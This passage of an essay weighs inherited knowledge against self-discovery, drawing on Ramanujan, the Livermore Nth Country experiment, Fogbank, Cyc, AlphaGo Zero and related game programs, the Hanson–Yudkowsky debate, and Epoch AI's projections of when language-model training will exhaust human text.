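Hardy thought that about two-thirds of Ramanujan's best Indian work was rediscovery. The mathematician Bruce Berndt, who spent decades proving the results in Ramanujan's notebooks and counted 3,254 of them, called this much too high in a 2001 interview with K. Srinivasa Rao. Nobody can settle the figure exactly. Hardy saw Ramanujan almost every day for years but never asked him which books he had read, and he could not tell what Ramanujan had discovered about elliptic functions from what he had learned elsewhere. Experimenters who test whether a language model can rediscover a result also have trouble telling discovery from prior knowledge.

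Ramanujan's notebooks contain few errors. *Percentage of Ramanujan's conjectures that were proven correct* (2018) quotes Berndt's guess of five or ten serious mistakes among more than 3,000 results. But Ramanujan's work on prime numbers, which he considered most important, went badly wrong. He found for himself that the number of primes below a large number x is roughly x/log x, which only a few great mathematicians had guessed before him. He then gave more elaborate formulas and wrongly told Hardy that their error was negligible.

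Hardy's obituary *Srinivasa Ramanujan* (1921) traces this failure to a gap in Ramanujan's reading. The values at which the zeta function equals zero determine how far the true count of primes differs from a smooth formula. Most of the important ones are complex numbers, and Ramanujan knew almost nothing about functions of a complex variable. His theory was what the subject might look like if the zeta function had no complex zeros.

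His method also explains where he succeeded. Ramanujan calculated many examples by hand, spotted a pattern and revised it until it fitted. A few numerical checks to many decimal places will expose almost any mistake in an algebraic formula, but with primes such checks can mislead even the best mathematicians. One estimate of the number of primes below x, li(x), had been too high in every case anyone had checked, up to a billion, and Carl Friedrich Gauss had thought it probably always would be. In 1912 John Littlewood proved that it is too low infinitely often, though at numbers far beyond any that people could check. Ramanujan could not have discovered such an error by calculation, and he did not yet have a clear idea of what a proof was.

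In Cambridge, Hardy taught Ramanujan what he was missing. Within a few years Ramanujan had a reasonable knowledge of the theory and could tell when he had proved something, and Hardy saw no decline in his flow of original ideas. In the obituary, Hardy still wondered whether the loss of originality from an earlier education would have outweighed the gain. He later called this idea "ridiculous sentimentalism" and judged that the years without teaching had done irreparable damage. Inherited knowledge was therefore an accelerant for the formulas, many of which Ramanujan could reach without it, but a bottleneck for the primes, at least over the decade he worked alone.

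Ramanujan is better evidence of how much a small amount of reading can support than of what most people could do, because he was extraordinary. Carr's summaries gave him notation, a sense of which questions mattered, and thousands of true statements to practise on.

### Three physicists and a bomb design

In May 1964 the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in California began a secret study of whether a few capable physicists could design a credible atomic bomb from public sources. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* says that Livermore picked its recruits for their ignorance of the subject. David Dobson and David Pipkorn, both recently qualified physicists, started part-time, and Robert Selden joined in March 1965. They could not see classified documents or discuss their ideas with the laboratory's weapons experts. The study was planned to last a year.

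*Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) states that the team finished its design in December 1966, after two and a half years and about three person-years of work. The team considered the design credible without a test. Censors removed the laboratory's main conclusions from the public version of the report, but Dobson later recalled an official telling the team that its bomb would have been about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

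The designers said they had two advantages over the scientists who built the first bombs at Los Alamos during the war. The designers already knew that a bomb could be built, and they could read the large literature on explosives, shock waves, nuclear physics and reactors published since 1945. They chose the harder of two known approaches because it was more of a challenge, and thought the easier one would have taken much less time.

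In late 1965 they decided that certain calculations were essential and expected to submit a final design within a month or two. The design took about another year, because the calculations led to an understanding they had not known they lacked. They wrote that if they had foreseen the delay, they would have submitted a design based on what they understood in 1965.

The result is limited evidence of what outsiders can do. The team did not have to produce nuclear material or build anything. When they needed an experiment, they described it in writing, and a committee of senior Livermore staff supplied the answer that a real country's engineers would have had to find. Writing was slow and caused misunderstandings, but it gave them access to decades of practical experience. The physics was also good enough that they could replace much of the testing with calculation. They saw no way to produce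 a credible hydrogen bomb design without tests, although they admitted that further study might change their minds.

### Skill that nobody wrote down

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi drew nearly the opposite lesson from nuclear weapons. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can record in words or symbols, from tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes them as saying that tacit knowledge has not been written down and perhaps cannot be. People pass it on by working together, so it can disappear when they retire.

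In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recalled that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in 1995 that if weapons designers stop working and train no successors, a country could in effect uninvent its weapons. Researchers still use the idea. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) lists the erosion of tacit knowledge as one of the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

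Something similar happened by accident with Fogbank, the code name for a secret material in some American warheads. The United States closed the plant that made it, then needed more when it began refurbishing the warheads. By then many experienced workers had retired, and a congressional investigation found that the nuclear weapons agency had kept few records of the process. Edwards (2009), in *How the US forgot how to make Trident missiles*, reported a delay of at least a year and a cost of $69 million.

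A 2009 Los Alamos article, discussed in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, traced the trouble to an impurity in the original ingredients. Modern purification removed it, so the new material did not match the old. Like the people who roasted nardoo, the first workers did not need to know why their process worked. They were unaware that the impurity mattered, so even complete records of what they understood might not have helped.

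The agency did recover the process, and in a statement on the website of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation it describes the new Fogbank as at least as good as the original. Fogbank shows that lost skill can be recovered, but that recovery can be slow even for a wealthy government that knows the material exists and has made it before. Each attempt meant producing a hazardous substance, and the agency couldn't tell from a failed batch which step was wrong.

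The Livermore experiment and Fogbank are compatible because they concern different work. Three newcomers could derive a design on paper from published physics. The knowledge they didn't need, or got from the committee, was mostly about making things, which MacKenzie and Spinardi expected to be the difficult part.

### What an AI system would have

Rediscovery was fastest when people shared a large stock of earlier knowledge, knew that an answer existed, and could test their ideas easily. A language model has more written knowledge than any of them did, including research in dozens of languages, whereas Ramanujan could not read German. It has much less of the unwritten skill, except where someone has recorded it. Thousands of copies of one model share the same gaps, so they may overlook the same things, just as a thousand people with Ramanujan's books might all have made the same mistakes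 about primes.

Knowing that an answer exists helps an AI recover old results, but an AI working on an unsolved problem usually lacks that knowledge. The problem may have no solution, or not the one people expect. One important exception in AI research is data efficiency. The human brain learns from far less data than a language model does, so an AI looking for a more efficient way to learn knows that one is possible, much as Dobson and his colleagues knew that a bomb could be built. But it does not know whether current computers can run such a method at a reasonable cost.

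Fields differ most in how quickly and cheaply ideas can be tested. A proof checker would have rejected Ramanujan's arguments about primes within seconds, and a program either passes its tests or doesn't. An AI working on a material like Fogbank would have to wait for each batch, as people do. AI research falls in between. An AI can try a new training method on a small model in hours, but a method that does best in every small trial may still fail in a model a thousand times larger, and checking that requires an expensive training run.

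## Hand-coded knowledge and self-taught game players

AI researchers have tried two opposite ways of getting knowledge into a machine. In 1984, a project called Cyc began entering common sense into a computer by hand. In 2017, a program called AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Cyc never became the general intelligence its founder hoped for, while AlphaGo Zero became the strongest Go program in the world within weeks. But Go is a very unusual thing to learn, so this contrast doesn't show that human knowledge is of little use to a machine.

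### The case for entering knowledge by hand

Cyc's founder, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, first tried to build programs that made discoveries on their own. His Automated Mathematician of 1976 began with about a hundred simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb for choosing what to explore. It arrived at the natural numbers and the primes, though Lenat watched it run and supplied the names. Then it stopped producing interesting concepts and went back to elementary arithmetic. A successor, Eurisko, could also invent new rules of thumb. It designed a bizarre fleet of 96 ships that won a space-battle tournament in 1981, but it eventually stalled too.

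Lenat concluded that both programs had started with too little knowledge. He and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of programs that imitate human experts, turned this into a general theory in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). They argued that a system performs a task well mainly because of the specific things it knows about that task. They thought researchers already understood reasoning methods well enough, so they saw knowledge as the bottleneck.

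Their best example was Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules. For one chemical formula, geometry alone allowed 42,867,912 arrangements of the atoms. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form cut this to about 14.7 million, and rules for reading one kind of laboratory measurement cut it to 1.3 million. After Feigenbaum and his colleagues added chemists' rules for reading another kind, only one candidate remained. A computer 43 million times faster could have searched the original list, but getting the rules from chemists was much easier than building one.

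Expert programs like Dendral failed badly outside their specialities. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a program for diagnosing skin diseases that decides a rusty car has measles. They thought the remedy was to give programs the common sense that people fall back on when their expertise doesn't apply. In their view, a program couldn't learn this by itself, because learning depends on what the learner already knows, and a program that knows almost nothing learns too slowly to get started.

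Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed a plan in three stages. People would first enter broad knowledge by hand. The program would then know enough to learn faster by reading, and once it reached the frontier of human knowledge, it would run its own research. They estimated that the first stage would need fewer than a million entries, about two hundred person-years of work, $50 million and a decade. They did not claim to know whether discovery would speed up or slow down beyond the frontier.

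### What became of Cyc

Cyc's staff wrote facts in a logical language that a computer could reason with. Lenat (1995) gives examples in English: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is also a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. The staff also built more than a thousand specialised reasoning programs, because a general one was too slow to search so many facts.

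The project took far more work than its founders expected. In his history *Cyc*, Yuxi Liu estimates that it took $200 million and 2,000 person-years over forty years to produce 30 million rules, and he finds no evidence of general intelligence. Lenat repeatedly predicted that Cyc would soon learn mostly by reading, but it never did. Cyc did have some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system that let Cleveland Clinic doctors search for potential participants in clinical studies and showed the reasoning behind each match. Liu found that such products did much the same work as ordinary database and expert systems.

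Cyc's failure is weak evidence against the idea that machines need human knowledge. Language models later acquired a great deal of common sense by training on far more human writing than Cyc's staff could have typed. A model can pick up many of the facts that Lenat assumed were too obvious for anyone to publish, like the one about peanut butter, because stories and conversations make sense only if those facts are true.

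Lenat and Feigenbaum were therefore right that programs of the 1980s lacked broad knowledge, but wrong about how to supply it. They listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among vain hopes, but much bigger neural networks turned out to be a large part of the answer. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, the psychologist Gary Marcus accepts that Cyc won't replace language models, but argues that researchers still have to achieve Lenat's goal of getting machines to represent common sense and reason about it.

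### Hanson and Yudkowsky on knowledge and architecture

Cyc became a test case in a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, which they later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They disagreed about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, which they called "foom". The answer depended largely on whether an AI's ability comes mainly from its architecture (the basic design of how it learns and thinks) or from the content it has accumulated.

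Yudkowsky admired Eurisko and said that Lenat had gone on to waste his life on Cyc. Hanson replied that anyone who thought so highly of Eurisko should take seriously what Lenat had learned from it. If AI systems learn slowly because they know so little, a system with a clever new architecture won't leap ahead, because it will still have to acquire the knowledge. Hanson also pointed out that Cyc contained only a small fraction of common sense, which gave little reason to expect human-level AI soon.

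Yudkowsky answered that Cyc didn't contain real knowledge. He suggested replacing every English word in a program with a random symbol and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play just as well, but Cyc would be left with little more than counting and some simple logic. Hanson objected that people couldn't hold a conversation either if someone scrambled all their words. That is a fair reply to the test, but Yudkowsky's more important objection was that intelligence is the ability to learn many things, and Cyc's builders had copied the results of human learning without the process that produced them.

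He expected a well-designed mind to need much less data and computation than a person. A few programmers could teach it at first, and it could then learn from the large amount of electronic text available. He pointed to the gap between humans and chimpanzees, as he later did in answering Chollet.

Hanson thought minds were more like cities, which work well because people got thousands of details right, and which nobody could redesign from a single insight. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted to use better tools to build still better tools, and he understood where computing was going earlier than almost anyone. Yet his team never became radically more productive. Hanson believed that tools also need many small improvements from a large community of users. He accepted that evolution had probably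 left room for better mental architectures, but saw no reason to think they would be easy to find.

Language models have since provided partial support for both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson had predicted that if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat believed, serious AI projects would import it from Cyc. The companies behind today's leading models instead used a general learning method trained on human text, which is closer to what Yudkowsky described. But their models need far more text than any person could read in a lifetime, so his expectation of a mind that needs little data has not come true. The content was as important as Hanson said, though nobody had to write it out in logic.

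### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

Lenat and Feigenbaum had allowed for exceptions to their theory. They thought a fast enough computer might beat everyone at chess without much knowledge, because the task was narrow and the required level of skill was fixed. Go is a similar task, but it has so many possible positions that brute force had never worked well. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the one who controls more of the board wins.

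Earlier versions of AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, learned first from human games. One of them beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero started from random play instead. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a cycle with four steps:

1. A neural network takes in the board and its recent history. It outputs a probability *p* for each possible move, and a value *v* that estimates who will win.
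2. A search program uses the network to look ahead, running 1,600 simulations before each move. At each point in a simulation, it follows the move with the highest *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average value of the positions that the move has led to so far. *U* is a bonus proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the network's probability for the move and *N* is how often the search has already tried it. The search therefore begins with moves that the network rates highly, and then concentrates on those that turn out well.
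3. The program plays both sides of a game, using the search to choose every move. The rules then determine the winner, *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network so that *p* moves closer to π, the proportion of simulations that tried each move, and *v* moves closer to *z*. In symbols, it reduces (*z* − *v*)² − π·log *p*, plus a small penalty that keeps the network from memorising its games.

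The cycle works because the search usually finds better moves than the network would by itself. As the network learns to imitate the search, the next search starts from better guesses and finds better moves. To prevent setbacks, a new network replaced the current best one for self-play only if it won more than 55 per cent of 400 games against it.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games. This network won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a version that used human games and hand-designed features and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

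Self-play would take a person far longer than these results suggest. Someone who played three games of Go a day would need about 4,500 years to play 4.9 million. AlphaGo Zero replaced human experience with an enormous amount of its own, which was practical only because a computer can play Go so quickly.

### How much the human games were worth

DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players. The human games made this network much stronger at first, and it remained better at predicting professionals' moves. But AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within the first 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues concluded that learning without human data took only a few hours longer and led to much stronger play.

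However, one network only copied human moves, while the other improved through self-play, so the comparison doesn't show that starting with human games does lasting harm. AlphaGo Master trained on human games and then through self-play, and it still lost to AlphaGo Zero. But it also used hand-designed features, so its defeat can't be attributed to the human games alone.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what Go players know, including many joseki, the standard sequences of moves for the corners of the board. After 47 hours of training, it preferred a corner invasion that professionals also often play, but it later switched to a variation that people had not known. It also learned some things in a different order from people, taking a long time to learn "ladders", a type of running capture that human beginners learn almost immediately.

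A program that teaches itself can also miss something obvious to people. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, a top Go program that had learned mainly through self-play. The attacking program got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not recognize the danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the tactic and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. KataGo had probably met few such positions in self-play, because an opponent that plays like KataGo would rarely create them.

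### What people still supplied

AlphaGo Zero started with some human knowledge. Its designers gave it the rules of Go, including which moves are legal and how to score a finished game. The network's layout matched the grid of the board, and training used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position produces an equivalent one.

The rules also served as a perfect simulator, so the program could calculate the exact board position after any sequence of moves with almost no computation. Every game had a clear winner, so nobody had to judge whether the program had played well. Few problems outside games have either a perfect simulator or such a clear measure of success.

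People also supplied the learning method, so AlphaGo Zero benefited from a great deal of human knowledge about machine learning even though it used none about Go. DeepMind's researchers took the network's basic structure from work on image recognition, and had years of experience with earlier versions of AlphaGo. They found that this structure added over 600 points to its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Using one network to both choose moves and evaluate positions, instead of two separate networks, added about 600 more.

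The same method soon worked for other board games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. The best chess programs at the time judged positions with formulas that experts had refined over decades. In 100 games against one of them, Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Critics said the conditions had disadvantaged Stockfish, but in a later match of 1,000 games AlphaZero won 155 and lost six.

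### What Hanson and Yudkowsky concluded

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, written in October 2017, Yudkowsky counted the result as evidence for his side. As he understood Hanson's view, accumulated knowledge would prevent any AI from improving very rapidly. Yet AlphaGo Zero had discarded human knowledge of Go and become stronger. One laboratory had built it with a fairly simple design, without needing parts from a large market of specialised companies. In about two years, programs had gone from never beating professionals to far surpassing them, without improving their own design. Yudkowsky admitted losing money betting against such fast progress.

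He acknowledged that Go is a closed system, but noted that people had still needed centuries to learn to play it well. He argued that anyone who wanted to maintain Hanson's position would have to claim that the real world contains many facts that even a very fast AI can't learn quickly. He thought people should state that assumption openly and look for evidence against it.

Hanson replied that software developers already had many simple, general tools that outperform people, such as programs that sort lists or fit a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He said most practical problems still require complicated combinations of tools, where getting the details right matters more than any one design. He doubted that a small team could surpass the rest of the world across the full range of economic tasks, and he thought success at one game was little evidence about that. He suggested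 looking at how complex the strongest broad systems turn out to be.

By that test, language models are evidence against Hanson's view in one respect, because a single basic design can write software, translate and answer medical questions. But developers still put much work into data and training for particular skills, as he would have expected. Yudkowsky was right about the speed of learning in Go, but generalizing from Go to other fields is as uncertain here as in his reply to Chollet.

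### Games with fewer advantages

DeepMind's MuZero, introduced in 2019, looked ahead without access to the game's rules. It learned to predict good moves, likely results and rewards, and planned with those predictions. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and set a record across 57 Atari video games.

MuZero still trained by playing the real games, which determined its legal moves and whether it won. It also scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game where players must complete a long series of actions before earning any points. A person who sees a key and a locked door can guess what to do, but a program that acts at random almost never reaches the first reward. Agent57, another DeepMind program, outscored the average human player at this game in 2020, after its designers added a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The bonus made up for the program's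 lack of common sense, but the program still needed an enormous amount of play.

The video game *StarCraft II* makes exploration even harder. Players build an economy and an army in real time without seeing most of what their opponent is doing, and the benefits of a good strategy may appear only after thousands of actions. DeepMind's AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games. During self-play, DeepMind also rewarded it for following strategies from those recordings and discouraged it from straying too far from human play. In 2019, it was rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players.

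Oriol Vinyals and colleagues tested how much the recordings of human games mattered by training smaller versions of their StarCraft program with different amounts of human data. The version with none was by far the weakest. Training was limited, so the test doesn't show that a program can't learn StarCraft from scratch. In *Dota 2*, another complex video game, OpenAI Five learned without human games and beat the world champions in 2019. It trained for ten months and played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of games. Its designers also built in experienced players' knowledge of what to aim for by awarding points for intermediate achievements, such as collecting gold.

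Diplomacy is a different problem. Seven players compete for control of Europe, and nobody can win without cooperating with some of the others. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program that plays perfectly can't lose on average, whatever its opponent does. With seven players, the best move depends on what the others expect. A program that learned only by playing itself can do badly with people who follow different conventions, just as a driver who learned to drive on the left would do badly in France.

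In 2021 Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta trained a program called DORA from scratch to play Diplomacy without negotiation. It became superhuman at a two-player version. In the full game, DORA did poorly against six programs that had learned from human games, and one of those programs also did poorly against six copies of DORA. Each had learned a way of playing that worked among programs trained like it. More self-play would not have solved this, because the rules don't determine which conventions people use.

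Meta's next program, Diplodocus, combined self-play with a penalty for straying too far from human behaviour. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, two versions of it scored higher on average than everyone who had played more than two games. Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, also negotiated in English, using a language model trained on messages from about 40,000 human games. Cicero scored more than twice the human average in an online league. Information about people was a bottleneck for Diplomacy, since a program can't cooperate with people without a model of how they play.

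### Taking new ideas from AlphaZero

People might be able to learn things that a self-taught program discovers and they don't yet know. In 2025 Lisa Schut and colleagues published a method for finding such ideas in AlphaZero's chess play. They looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero chose from weaker alternatives. They discarded patterns that also explained human games well, and kept only those that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples.

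The researchers then tested the remaining concepts on four leading grandmasters. Each player tried to solve chess positions that illustrated a few of the concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero would have made in them, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the new positions than in the first set. The sample was small, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to this type of position. The grandmasters had no explanation in words, so they had to work out from AlphaZero's moves what the positions had in common.

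## The supply of human text

A Go program can produce as many new games as it has time to play, but human writing accumulates only as fast as people write, however many chips an AI company owns. If training sets keep growing faster than the supply of human writing, they will reach a data wall, the point at which training could use more useful human text than is available. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that the field had reached "peak data". He compared data to a fossil fuel, because there is only one internet, and predicted the end of pretraining as researchers then knew it.

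The best-known estimate of when language models will run out of human text comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. They expected language models to exhaust this stock sometime between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028.

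### How Epoch estimated the stock

Nobody has counted the web directly, so Epoch started from Google's index. The researchers searched for words whose frequency in ordinary web text they knew, and used the number of results to estimate the number of pages. They arrived at about 250 billion, though anything from 100 billion to 1,200 billion was plausible. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes:

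250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, Villalobos and colleagues give a median of 510 trillion.

Much of this text is spam, repetition or otherwise useless for training. Epoch concluded from other groups' filtering experiments that developers could use between 10 and 40 per cent of it without making their models noticeably worse. Keeping a fifth leaves about 100 trillion tokens. Developers can train on the same text several times, which Epoch treated as equivalent to having three to five times as much of it. Three times 100 trillion gives the headline figure of 300 trillion, so the world has far fewer tokens of distinct, good text than that.

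The stock of human text grows slowly. Google's index has stayed roughly the same size for a decade, perhaps because old pages disappear about as fast as new ones appear. The number of internet users rises by 2 to 4 per cent a year. Epoch estimates that the stock grows by between zero and 10 per cent a year.

The filtering and repetition steps depend on what developers know how to do, and that has changed before. Epoch AI forecast in 2022 that high-quality text would run out by 2024. The forecast assumed that about half of a good training set had to come from sources such as books and scientific papers, which put the stock at about 10 trillion tokens. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than such collections, which raised Epoch's estimate fivefold. The discovery that training on the same text more than once also helps raised it by a further factor of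 two to five.

### Projecting the date

In 2024 the largest known training sets held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and they had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. If a developer started with 15 trillion tokens in mid-2024 and kept to that rate, while a usable stock of 300 trillion tokens grew by 5 per cent a year, its training set would be as large as the stock by early 2028.

| Middle of | Training set (trillion tokens) | Usable stock (trillion tokens) |
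|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 15 | 300 |
| 2025 | 36 | 315 |
| 2026 | 86 | 331 |
| 2027 | 207 | 347 |
| 2028 | 498 | 365 |

The training set overtakes the stock after about 3.6 years, in early 2028. With a stock of only 100 trillion tokens, this would happen in late 2026, and with 1,000 trillion, in mid-2029. A tenfold error in the stock therefore moves the date by less than three years. Pablo Villalobos similarly told Nature (2024) that ten times more data would allow only about three years of growth.

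The date also depends on how fast training sets grow. Epoch has since published estimates of 2.7-fold and 3.7-fold a year. At 3.7-fold, the training set in this example would overtake the stock in late 2026.

### Why larger models call for more text

Developers want more text because of a regularity that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, known as the Chinchilla scaling law after the model they trained to test it. It predicts a model's loss, *L*, which measures how badly the model predicts text:

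*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

*N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. *E* is the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by using a model too small to represent all the patterns in language, and the third is the loss added by training on too little text.

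Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens of text takes about 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. The loss is lowest at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, which researchers call the compute-optimal ratio. At that ratio, *D* = √(20*C*/6), where *C* is the total number of operations. With a hundred times more computation, the compute-optimal model is ten times larger and is trained on ten times more text. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, compute-optimal training sets would grow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, each year, which is close to the observed growth.

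Developers could still make progress after using all the available text by making models larger, which shrinks the second term but leaves the third the same. Epoch calculates that enlarging models on a fixed 300 trillion tokens could bring gains equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in computation before levelling off, or a little under three years of growth at recent rates. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's researchers, limited his claim to efficiency, saying that without more data "you can't really scale up your models efficiently anymore", as PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data* reports.

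Most developers "overtrain" their models, giving a smaller model more text than the compute-optimal amount. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), companies rarely follow the 20-to-1 ratio for models they deploy because they pay for computation every time someone uses a model, and a smaller model costs less to run. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which is over 200 tokens per parameter, about ten times the compute-optimal ratio.

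Overtraining, which means training a model on more text per parameter than is compute-optimal, uses up the supply of human text sooner. For the same amount of computation, raising the ratio of text to parameters fivefold requires √5 (about 2.2) times as much text, which moves Epoch's projected date for exhausting the supply to 2027. Raising the ratio a hundredfold requires ten times as much text and moves the date to 2025.

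### How the forecast looks in late 2026

Disclosed training sets are still far below 300 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, has one of the largest, at about 40 trillion according to Tramel's *synthetic pretraining tracker*. Alibaba's Qwen3, released the same month, used 36 trillion. More recent models have used less. Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2.5-Pro on 27 trillion, according to akmaier's *Xiaomi at the Trillion-Parameter Table*. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives 17 trillion for a model from the American company Arcee. AI models wrote more than 8 trillion of those tokens, according to Neurohive's *Trinity-Large-Thinking 400B*.

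Epoch AI also lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Dividing the model's estimated training computation by the computation needed per token gives a similar number, so the figure was probably inferred rather than disclosed by OpenAI.

The disclosed figures therefore fall well short of the 86 trillion projected for 2026, but they are ambiguous evidence about whether human text is running out. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of their main training sets, and the companies that do usually have less computing power. The sizes could also have stagnated because good text is already scarce. Villalobos and colleagues cite an experiment in which training repeatedly on the best tenth of a web collection worked as well as adding the rest. A developer who finds the same may reuse good pages instead of collecting more bad ones.

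Epoch AI's later forecast, *AI in 2030*, is more pessimistic about text than its earlier one but more optimistic about AI. Epoch thinks training could plausibly exhaust public text before 2027, but expects images, video and text written by models to make up the difference, giving developers enough data for training to keep growing until 2030.

Website owners have meanwhile made some of the best text harder to get. Nature reports that the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group, audited the highest-quality and most-used web sources. Owners had closed between 20 and 33 per cent of the text in these sources to AI companies' crawlers in 2024, up from under 3 per cent in 2023. In the projection above, losing a third of the stock would bring the date forward by only about six months. The effect could be larger, because the owners who block crawlers include newspapers and other publishers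 of carefully edited text.

People are also writing less on some of the sites that models learned the most from. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, used to receive more than 200,000 new questions a month. Within two years of ChatGPT's release, it received fewer than 50,000, according to *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that over a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's release show signs of AI authorship.

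This hardly changes the size of the stock, which was growing slowly anyway, but it matters more for new knowledge. People will write far fewer questions and answers about a programming tool released in 2026 than about one released in 2012, and models learned the older tool largely from such discussions.

Shortages also vary by language. Chinese makes up only 1.3 per cent of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026). The Chinese government has a 2028 plan to build national datasets for AI.

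### Private text, books and video

Epoch estimates that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion (a thousand trillion) tokens. Using all of it would delay the point when AI developers run out of human text by only about a year and a half. Much of it is poor training material, competing companies control different parts, and using private messages would seriously violate their authors' privacy.

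AI companies also buy printed books. Booksellers report orders for a thousand to a million used books at a time, according to 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*. If an average book contains 100,000 tokens, a million books add only 0.1 trillion tokens, so companies presumably want them for their quality and for knowledge that isn't online.

Paying people to write general text would be too expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing all day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Commissioning text makes sense only for specific skills that models lack.

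Images and video are more plentiful. The 2024 paper estimated the world's stock at about 1,650 trillion tokens and argued that this was too small to prevent a shortage, while *AI in 2030* suggests that such material could increase the public stock of data tenfold or more. Developers already use it. The Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on about 15 trillion mixed visual and text tokens, according to *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026). But a token of video may not be as useful as a token of text, since a million hours of street footage might teach a model a lot about how objects move but nothing about contract law.

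### Getting more from the same text

In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured the effect of training a model repeatedly on the same text. Up to about four passes were almost as good as new text. According to the summary in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), further passes brought meaningful gains until about the sixteenth and none after about the fortieth.

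Their formula, which *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains, makes each extra pass worth less than the one before. With *U* distinct tokens and *R* passes after the first, the amount of new text that would be equally useful is

*U* × [1 + *R*\*(1 − e^(−*R*/*R*\*))].

The constant *R*\* was about 15.4 in their experiments. At that value, four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text, sixteen passes 10.6 times, and forty passes 15.2 times. More passes can never be worth over 16.4 times the original text. Epoch based its allowance for repetition on this work, but used a much lower figure because so many passes would waste computation.

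More recently, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how far a developer could get with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. They used just 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary methods, too many passes or too many parameters eventually made the model worse because it overfitted, memorising its training text at the expense of patterns that apply to new text. Muennighoff's formula can't capture this, since it never predicts that another pass will do harm, and his team had excluded most of the runs that overfitted.

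Kim and colleagues made two main changes:

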